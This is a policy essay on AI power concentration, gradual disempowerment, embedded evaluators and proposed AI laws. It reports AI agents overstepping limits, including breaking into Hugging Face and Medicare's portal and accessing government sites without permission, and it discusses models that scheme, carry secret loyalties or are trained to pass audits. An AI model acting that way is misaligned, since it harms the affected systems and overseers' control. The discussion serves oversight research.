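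Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call measures "uniform improvements" if they reduce the risk of either AI takeover or misuse without increasing the other. They expect more of these in governance than in alignment techniques. Their examples include slowing the race between developers, outside risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and checks on who buys large amounts of computing power.

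Adding power concentration complicates the comparison, because governments and companies may themselves misuse AI. The table gives a rough judgement of several measures.

| Measure | AI takeover | Misuse by outsiders | Seizure of power by insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits for hidden goals and loyalties | Less likely | Little effect | Less likely, if auditors don't report to the company's leader |
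| Strong security for model weights | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely for a single employee, but leaders keep their access |
| Records of internal use that leaders can't delete | Less likely | Little effect | Less likely |
| Repairing weak software and encryption | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Slowing the race between developers | Less likely | Less likely, because defenders have more time | Depends on who enforces the slowdown |
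| AI that accepts any correction | Less likely | Little effect | More likely |
| Publishing model weights | Uncertain | More likely | Less likely |

Audits are among the most promising measures because they could reveal both scheming and secret loyalties. An auditor could test for either by comparing the model's behaviour with and without signs that it is being watched. Unlike scheming, a secret loyalty is planned by a person, who could also train the model to pass the audit. Auditors therefore need the training records as well as the finished model.

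Developers could also make less use of models that never refuse. They sometimes create these for testing, and a leader could use one to help plan a coup. One suggestion in the discussion of the coup paper was to keep refusals in the models employees use, create versions without them only for particular tests, and delete those versions afterwards. This might reduce other dangers too. To test their hacking abilities, OpenAI had weakened the safeguards on the models that broke into Hugging Face. The testing was a precaution against misuse, but it may have contributed to a loss of containment.

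Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want researchers to look for alignment methods that prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over an AI's behaviour. They consider robustness and AI control promising. AI control doesn't require a more obedient model, but somebody has to operate the limits on the model, and a leader who could switch them off would still have an advantage over everyone else.

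### How to measure the tradeoffs

Most of the evidence so far is plausible arguments and single examples. Researchers could learn more by training versions of the same model with and without an alignment technique, then measuring how often each version pursued goals of its own and how much it helped a person with a harmful plan. One group of testers would have only a customer's access, and another would be able to retrain the model, as a company leader could. If the technique greatly reduced misaligned behaviour but barely increased the help the second group got with harmful plans, the tradeoff would be weak for that technique.

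Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly propose that safety tests cover misuse by developers and thieves as well as customers, and that papers on alignment include a short assessment of how someone could misuse the method.

To assess the relative progress problem, researchers would need to compare how much a technique reduces dangerous behaviour with how much it speeds up AI research. They would also need to estimate whether companies would have developed the technique anyway for commercial reasons. If so, public funding for it would have added little risk and little safety.

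How serious the conflict over access is depends largely on how long a restricted ability stays exclusive. If other developers match it within weeks, restriction gives little protection against criminals and little extra power to insiders, but if they take years, both effects could be large. Companies could measure this by recording when they first found an ability and when a publicly available model matched it. Anthropic and OpenAI chose not to publish exact timelines for their cryptography discoveries, but they could give them to an independent body.

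Audits would be the easiest to test. One team could give some models secret loyalties and others misaligned goals, leave the rest unchanged, and ask a second team to identify which models were which. If the same methods found both kinds of hidden goal, even in models trained to evade detection, spending on audits would reduce both risks. If the methods found only the misaligned models, companies would need separate protection against their own leaders.

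## Whether sharing the benefits of AI also shares power

People could lose most of their influence even if no AI system escapes control and no executive stages a coup. In their public plans, developers respond to this danger mainly by promising everyone access to AI and a share of the prosperity it brings. The first principle in OpenAI's policy agenda is "democratization", under which the company promises to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few".

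Receiving benefits is different from holding power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. Someone with a generous income may still have no way to object when the provider changes the terms. They also point out that a developer could make its AI widely available and still capture almost all the economic gains because of how the market works.

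### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The main account of this danger is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues. Its argument has five steps:

1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role.
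3. Competition pushes organisations to make the switch, even if their leaders would rather keep people.
4. Once organisations no longer need people, they have less reason to serve them.
5. Each loss of influence makes the others harder to reverse.

Duvenaud explained the argument in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Economists often object that there is always more useful work to do, so people can always find a job at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks employing people may become more trouble than it is worth. Companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, for example. A hospital that still used human surgeons would look irresponsible if AI made far fewer mistakes.

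Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. In his view, being needed limits how bad people's lives can get.

The cultural part of the argument is the least developed. Societies with very harmful customs used to lose out to others, which kept culture roughly in line with people's needs, but Duvenaud thinks this pressure is now weak. AI systems will also produce more of the culture, and people will get more of their ideas from talking to AI.

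These losses could reinforce one another. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes could also use AI to shape what they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise and demand their influence back.

Delegating decisions to AI is not enough to disempower people. They already delegate to doctors and civil servants, and can still change the rules or dismiss them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, which could be true even while they are numerous and rich.

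Duvenaud expects the early stages to be pleasant for most people, because goods and services would become much cheaper. The danger would come later, when a much larger machine economy competed with people for land or energy. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be as bad as extinction. They write that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not prevent this, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

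### A country with a dividend for everyone

Suppose a country of 10 million people automates nearly all of its work. Every citizen gets a capable AI assistant and a dividend of $30,000 a year, as much as the average person used to earn from work. The figures below are invented to show how the government's incentives would change.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $500 billion | $2,000 billion |
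| Wages | $300 billion | $50 billion |
| Tax revenue from wages | $120 billion | $20 billion |
| Tax revenue from profits and other capital income | $30 billion | $580 billion |
| Cost of the dividend | None | $300 billion |
| Revenue lost if everyone stopped working for a year | At least 80% | About 3% |

By most measures, this benefit sharing is a success. But before AI, a government that made its people poorer or drove them abroad would have lost much of its revenue. Now it could cut the dividend by a third, save $100 billion and lose almost no tax revenue.

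Suppose three AI companies each pay a third of the $580 billion. If one of them moved abroad, the government would lose about 32% of its revenue, roughly ten times what it would lose if every worker went on strike. A finance minister would have much more reason to listen to one chief executive than to the whole workforce. The government could perhaps seize the company's data centres, but that would give more power to officials rather than citizens.

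Some governments already rely largely on revenue that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, compares a state funded by AI profits with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. The paper claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, but this may make them better examples, because their rulers have used oil money to fund generous public services while giving citizens little say in government.

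Norway shows that a state can have oil wealth and remain democratic, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, and most of its adults still work and pay taxes.

### What bargaining power citizens would keep

Citizens in the example could still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability for AI agents, argues that protection against many kinds of disempowerment comes from politics, because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Many pensioners, for example, no longer work, but governments take great care not to offend them because they vote.

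State support for pensioners is a strong objection to the claim that governments look after only the people they need economically. But pensioners' votes count partly because soldiers, police officers and officials enforce election results, and AI doing those jobs might not if it were loyal to a president.

Elections could also continue but matter less. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time automated systems bypass human officials, the officials lose some of the expertise and standing they need to challenge a decision. Eventually, people would keep formal authority but have no real power. In the future that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, candidates compete mainly on handouts, so voters decide little beyond the size of their dividend.

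Duvenaud thinks dependence on a dividend could make politics unstable. If lobbying the government were the only way to get a higher income, many citizens would become full-time activists. The government would then have a reason to limit their influence.

Citizens would have a stronger position if they owned some of the AI economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares policies for sharing the gains from AI. In its model, production needs thinking, which can come from people or AI, and physical capital, such as chips and robots. While AI is only a tool, workers keep a stable share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, physical capital becomes the bottleneck, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

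Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies that target ownership of this capital, or the income from it, would reduce inequality effectively. One is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in it. Another is a basic income that rises with capital income and that governments fund by taxing capital.

A basic income and company shares could provide citizens with the same income but different amounts of power. A government can cut a basic income in its next budget, but it would have to seize citizens' property to take away their shares. Shares could also carry votes at company meetings. However, a government could still seize the shares if it no longer feared its citizens, and citizens who were allowed to sell their shares might end up with neither income nor votes.

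*Token Taxes* argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The same timing applies to ownership and constitutional rights, because people can demand these most effectively while employers still need workers and armies still need soldiers.

### The best reply from developers

Developers can fairly object that the citizens in the example are passive. NDTV reported that Altman and Pachocki expect widespread access to capable AI to help people solve problems and start businesses. Such access could also help them organise. A tenant could prepare a legal case as well as the landlord's lawyers, residents could find the waste in a town's budget, and thousands of people could agree on demands and form a new party within days.

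People with enough money, time or expertise can already do all of these things. A right to see public records is of little use to someone who can't read 10,000 pages of them. If only companies and governments had capable AI, other safeguards would probably fail as well, so the developers are right that wide access is necessary.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI and Harvard, develops this reply in a July 2026 essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Barak says the views are personal and do not represent either institution. Barak argues that a "permanent underclass", with no valuable work and no chance of advancement, could not last while democracy survives. Few politicians in either American party are committed to completely free markets, and voters from both share a fear or dislike of AI. If AI caused most voters economic pain, the government would have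 to respond.

Barak worries that democracy might not survive, partly because of obedient AI officials and partly because legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive. Barak therefore wants the press, ordinary citizens and oversight bodies to have strong AI. An AI monitor could read every document, so officials couldn't hide wrongdoing in a large volume of paperwork. Its operators could also erase its memory afterwards, so it might be safe to show it more secrets than any human inspector sees.

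Personal AI helps people earn money only while they add something that customers can't get from their own assistants. It can help them organise even after that, because each citizen has one vote however little they produce. To hold officials to account, people also need legal rights, because an assistant can't examine records that the government keeps secret or force a minister to obey a court.

A person's power also depends on what everyone else has. Hadshar expects wealthy people to have much more computing power than others, and to turn money into AI labour more easily than they can now turn it into human labour. A billionaire who wants 10,000 more workers today has to find and organise them, but in future could pay for 10,000 more copies of an AI system. So a citizen with one excellent AI assistant may be more capable than before and still have less influence.

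The provider would also decide what the assistant may do. Duvenaud, who considers honest AI advice the main reason for hope, doubts that governments would let citizens use AI to organise very effective opposition. Governments might keep fully capable systems for themselves and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions". A good test of whether access gives people power is whether they can use an assistant to oppose the company that sells it or the government that regulates it.

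### Critics of gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Jedlička writes that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas real societies also resist. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may be more skilled than the Luddites and better able to organise.

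Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", because countries differ. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. People in some countries might keep much more influence than people in others.

If this criticism is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but people might still lose. The Luddites failed to stop the machines. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts, and AI might remove that kind of leverage. Competition could also undermine a country that chose to keep people in charge. Resistance is therefore most promising early, while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

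In an online discussion of the paper, one reader thought AI would probably leave a few people in power rather than create a world that nobody controls. The reader argued that companies today mostly serve their shareholders' interests, so if the AI is honest and people still own the companies, someone should get very rich. The reader asked for one plausible story in which every human loses, including the owners of AI.

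Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, replies that even chief executives understand only part of what happens in their companies. An executive who noticed that their company was doing harm might also be unable to stop, because competitors were doing the same. He adds that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. But he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small share of the income forever.

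The reader's objection is convincing about owners, at least in the early stages. It is much less reassuring for everyone else, since citizens who own little would lose their influence whether it went to a few shareholders or to nobody. Duvenaud also thinks the two dangers are connected, and that most likely people will slowly lose touch with an automated state and military before someone takes over quickly, perhaps in a coup.

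Other participants disagreed about whether well-aligned AI advisers would prevent all this. An optimist would say that people who learn from their AI that something bad is coming will ask how to stop it. A pessimist would answer that an assistant that does what people want won't make them want uncomfortable advice. People may also see a disaster coming and fail to agree on how to prevent it, as happened before the First World War.

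### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak's essay sorts the ways AGI could go badly into five overlapping groups:

- catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack;
- catastrophic misalignment and loss of control;
- a few people gaining power over a democracy, through extreme wealth or by making it authoritarian;
- authoritarian countries gaining power over democracies;
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine and no single cause explains the disaster.

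Barak is optimistic overall but guesses, without giving a probability, that if AGI turns out badly, the cause will be a hot mess. Barak compares this to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that no party had intended.

In one possible scenario, public opinion turns against AI because people blame it for large job losses. Companies build fewer data centres, so computing power becomes scarce and they reserve more of it for their most profitable customers. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, partly because it wants the computing power itself.

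After that, only AI companies and national security agencies use the best models. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme of its own. Each country fears what the other is building, until one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

A misalignment checklist would address only some of the risks in Barak's scenario. One or two internal models act in the outside world without permission, and better safeguards might prevent that. But no AI plans the war, and the people in charge could still lose their jobs, panic or attack first even if their models were perfectly obedient.

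Safeguards against a coup would also fail to address most of this scenario. Auditors would find no secret loyalties, and officials could restrict access to AI legally and for an understandable reason. The restriction might even be part of a plan to prevent misuse, although in this scenario keeping AI from the public also increases inequality and secrecy.

Other measures might help at several points in the scenario. Income support could reduce the anger over lost jobs, and people who aren't desperate are less likely to demand drastic decisions. Sharing the benefits of AI is therefore useful here even if it doesn't give people much power. A law could also require the government to lift emergency restrictions after a fixed period unless the legislature renewed them, and American and Chinese officials could agree in advance to exchange information after a serious incident.

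Barak recommends better alignment, stronger defences against attacks, updated laws and more use of AI by oversight bodies. Barak also wants companies to keep releasing advanced models to the public, with strong monitoring, and argues that a model reliable enough for national security should also be safe to release this way. That conclusion suits Barak's employer. It is also disputable, because an agency can vet a few hundred users much more thoroughly than a company can vet hundreds of millions.

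### What researchers could measure

A plan to address gradual disempowerment needs warning signs, because each change may not look alarming on its own. Some of these signs are already available in economic statistics, but others would require new records.

| Measure | Warning sign | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income | Wages make up less and less of national income | Citizens might own much of the capital |
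| Ownership of capital | A few people own most of the companies and chips | Shares might carry no votes |
| Tax base | The government gets less of its revenue from wages | Voters might still control spending |
| Dependence on suppliers | The government could not replace an AI supplier within, say, a year | Several suppliers might rely on the same chips |
| Decisions that need human agreement | AI systems can settle more decisions without people | AI might choose the options that people vote on |

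Ownership is already much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. If income shifted from wages to shares, it would depend less on labour, which everyone has, and more on shares, which very few people own much of. Growiec and colleagues also cite research that links AI development to a fall in the share of income that goes to workers in European regions.

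The tax base shows how much a government depends on its people. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that employers owe payroll taxes only on what they pay human employees, and that these taxes generally fund programmes such as pensions and healthcare.

Dependence on a few suppliers is already high. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If one of these companies used its position to control a government, that government would have few other companies to turn to, though these figures don't show that any of them does this.

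Political influence is harder to count. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the policy research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) suggest doing so by looking for decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems replaced two of the people, only one of the ten groups would be entirely human, so the three remaining people would have to agree unanimously to decide anything without an AI's vote.

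Moon and Boudreaux also warn about AI that never votes but decides which options reach the committee. All ten coalitions would still consist of people, but those people might never see the proposal they would have preferred. Researchers would therefore need records of who drafts and rejects options, as well as who votes. In the model's worst case, one minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a dictator or a group of AI systems, so researchers could use the same measure to warn of either.

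Nobody knows what level of any of these measures is dangerous. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check whether people could take decisions back from AI if necessary. A tax office could test this by switching off its AI for a week and seeing which decisions its staff could still make.

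## Who should plan for the risks a developer itself creates

Developers' plans mostly deal with danger from users or from the AI. Danger can also come from a company's own leaders, but they approve the company's plans, so they would have to write rules restricting themselves.

### Amodei on AI companies as a danger

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one.

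AI companies control data centres, know the most about using the best models, and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so many steps towards an AI autocracy would be illegal for them, or at least very suspicious. But Amodei thinks a company could, for example, use its products to brainwash its customers.

Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance can deal with this, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. A chief executive who used AI to gain political power might even make the shareholders richer. Amodei suggests that companies could publicly promise not to do certain things, perhaps as part of their governance rules:

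- build or stockpile military hardware in private;
- let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability;
- use their AI products as propaganda to turn public opinion in their favour.

These promises would restrain a company's leaders as well as its staff and models, which is unusual. But the essay says only that they may have value and doesn't commit Anthropic to them.

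The promise about computing power is the most relevant to an AI-enabled coup, because an executive secretly planning one would probably need to run many copies of a model without anyone asking why. To keep the promise, a company would have to record who runs what, limit how much computing power each person can use, and give somebody the authority to cut off even the chief executive's access. The limit would have to be low, because if a company could run 5 million copies of its best model, 1% of its computing power would give one person 50,000 AI workers.

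Amodei's worry seems sincere. In February, Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei was uneasy about how quickly and accidentally power had become concentrated in the industry. But sincerity may not be enough, because the January essay also warns, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that so much money and power will tempt the industry's leaders to play down the risks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he writes but notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

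### Rules for the model

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and behaviour the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself," as quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (California Law Review).

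Google DeepMind's definition of misuse depends on what the developer intends, so it leaves out harm the developer intends. Claude's constitution fills part of this gap by directing Claude to refuse an illegitimate order even if the developer intends it. If the training works, an AI workforce might refuse such an order from a chief executive, as human employees might.

The constitution also tells Claude not to undermine Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut it down or train a replacement. Secretly retraining Claude to help with a coup would not be legitimate, but Claude might not be able to distinguish this from ordinary retraining.

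The protection therefore depends on who can change the document. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, observes that Anthropic doesn't explain who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. He thinks the constitution shouldn't be hard to amend yet, because it is an early draft on very difficult questions. That is reasonable for most of it, but Anthropic could make the passage on illegitimate power harder to change than the rest.

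Other critics also focus on the company. Lawfare argues that treating Claude as a good person makes it harder to see that the real power lies with the corporation that builds, configures and sells access to the model. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for alignment, not a binding statement of Anthropic's beliefs or a source of legal liability.

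OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In its principles and policy agenda, OpenAI makes broader promises about its own conduct, but neither gives outsiders a way to enforce them.

| Document | Does it direct the model? | Does it restrain staff and leaders? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promises that Amodei suggests | No | Yes, if a company adopts them | The company, unless its governance rules require someone else's consent |
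| Claude's constitution | Yes | Only if the model refuses their orders | Anthropic, with no stated rule on who must approve |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes | Only if the model refuses their orders | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's principles and policy agenda | No | Only as a public promise | OpenAI |

A public promise might still have some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Karpf cites its former chair Lina Khan's view that it could be much more aggressive towards the AI industry. But a promise about who may use a company's internal computing power might not count as a statement to consumers.

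### What the embedded assessors examine

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models were aligned, including during training. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and on September 12 Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

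Evaluators with this role could check on a company's leaders. If the company had promised to limit how much computing power one person could use, for example, they could inspect the records. But the assessments that OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower, and each of the four organisations has a different task:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.
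- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. OpenAI also intends to have METR test its monitoring.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

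All four tasks concern how the model behaves, not who uses it or why. An obedient model that helped an executive plan a takeover could pass every assessment. Assessors might come across the plan while reading records of internal use, but they are looking for models that defy OpenAI.

The conditions of access also make it harder to discover misconduct by leaders. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee without OpenAI's advance approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who suspected the chief executive of misusing a model would have good reason to stay silent.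 OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The evaluators are also limited in what they can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models a dishonest leader would most want to use.

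OpenAI's terms for outside testers have improved in some ways. Under the contract terms in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers needed the company's written approval to publish. Now OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

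Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise concerns with it directly. This may be the most valuable part of the programme for addressing insider misuse, because the foundation controls the company and its board can act against executives. But the committee can't act on misuse that nobody has looked for, so OpenAI would have to widen the assessors' task to include it.

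Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Whether voluntary outsiders can be independent

Karpf thinks the approach has a basic flaw. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires them. Karpf expects evaluators without such backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. In Karpf's view, an evaluator who has the same skills as the Anthropic employees at the next desk but earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

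METR's work so far only partly supports this criticism. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving much faster than before and that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is evidence against the view that METR is a captured evaluator. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used AI, but they also decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

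METR's independence matters less than a company's control over what METR sees and publishes. An honest evaluator can report that a company withheld something without being able to tell the public what it was.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. The accord also mentions possible future laws.

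The accord encourages companies to add internal controls during training, set up a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their AI, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said this committee is each company's board (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks the accord.

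A board is the right place to report a chief executive if it can dismiss them. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace its directors, so Meta's board is a weak check on him. At any company, the auditor would also need instructions to examine how leaders use models, but the accord focuses on intrusions that nobody intended.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also suggested a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Görgen noted that the board had no defined members, timetable or powers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint standards body that would launch by early 2027 and define how companies should report incidents. If its definition of an incident included misuse by senior staff, employees would have a clear reason to report it, but the companies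 designing the body are the ones whose leaders that definition would cover.

### Proposals for new laws

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that voluntary steps should now become law. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law yet. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

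| Proposal | Main features | Would it reach a leader's private use of an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace of development | Possibly, if the evaluators may examine how leaders use models |
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Probably not |
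| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not if the company never releases the model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Possibly, if the evaluators may examine how leaders use models |

A rule that applies only when a model is released would not cover the most obvious case, in which a company's leader keeps the best model private. Liability for unintended actions would not cover a model that helps the leader seize power, because the leader intended that. Government evaluators inside companies seem the most promising option, since they would not depend on the company's invitation.

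Amodei's proposed limits on AI that improves itself could indirectly reduce the risks a developer creates. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Auditors could use that time to check the model for secret loyalties before it passes them on. A slower pace would also keep human researchers necessary for longer, which would make it harder for an executive to act without their help.

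*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Karpf had already complained that Amodei favours rules that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as tests and audits it already carries out. The rules might still be good, but a company is unlikely to propose the rules that would most restrain its own leaders.

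### The case for leaving it to governments

Some people think developers should plan for what they can control and leave institutions to governments. Google DeepMind takes roughly this view of structural risks. The argument is even stronger for risks from the power of a developer's own insiders, because chief executives aren't elected to decide how much power an AI company should have.

Events in 2026 also gave people reason to doubt that companies would report their own failures. In the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce discovered this, but OpenAI had not noticed. In June, another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in in August but did not notify the Australian government until September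 10, through a public mailbox.

OpenAI did not intend these accidents. A leader who deliberately misused a model would have a much stronger motive to hide it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said in a May 2026 statement that large technology companies "cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

### The case for planning inside the company

Others reply that only the developer can see and limit what its insiders do with unreleased models day to day. A regulator may not know that a model exists until the company discloses it. The company also keeps the records of who used the model and decides whether one person can start a large training run alone.

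Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about misalignment. Testing shortly before release could not have caught the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it did so much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures and monitoring as on the model. Both points apply to misuse by leaders too. For example, testing a model can't show whether an executive needs permission to use it.

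But the Transluce discovery weakens the claim that only developers can see what happens. Outsiders detected those intrusions because the agents left traces on other people's websites. An executive who used a model only to plan or to write persuasive messages might leave no such traces, so outsiders would need the company's internal records.

Employees are another internal check. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes how senior researchers have challenged executives, using the leverage of being hard to replace. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's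 safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed the concerns.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, one of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show why self-policing is dangerous. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an outside evaluator about a senior colleague.

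This check will also weaken once AI can do the researchers' work. Rules that staff negotiate now, such as a right to speak to assessors without permission, might stay in force after staff lose their bargaining power.

Developers can also act sooner than Congress. Starting next week, a company could require two people to approve any large private use of computing power. Most measures in the SAFE AI draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would start in about July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers before then, in 2027.

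### When the government is the danger

Government control of AI could shift the risk of extreme power concentration from chief executives to presidents. Torges estimates that about two-thirds of that risk already comes from routes that involve a head of government.

The regulators in all three congressional proposals would sit in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss. A president could therefore turn a regulator's power to stop dangerous chief executives against honest ones, for example by threatening to block a company's next model unless the company trained it to serve the president. Trump said at the signing of the September accord that the Justice Department and the FBI, which are also part of the executive branch, would handle regulatory issues.

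Companies can sometimes act as a check on governments. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic clashed with senior officials in the Trump administration, and Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers then made it harder for the company to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

Amodei recognises this danger in the January essay. His main fear there is that too few "fingers on the button" would let one person or a handful of people command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

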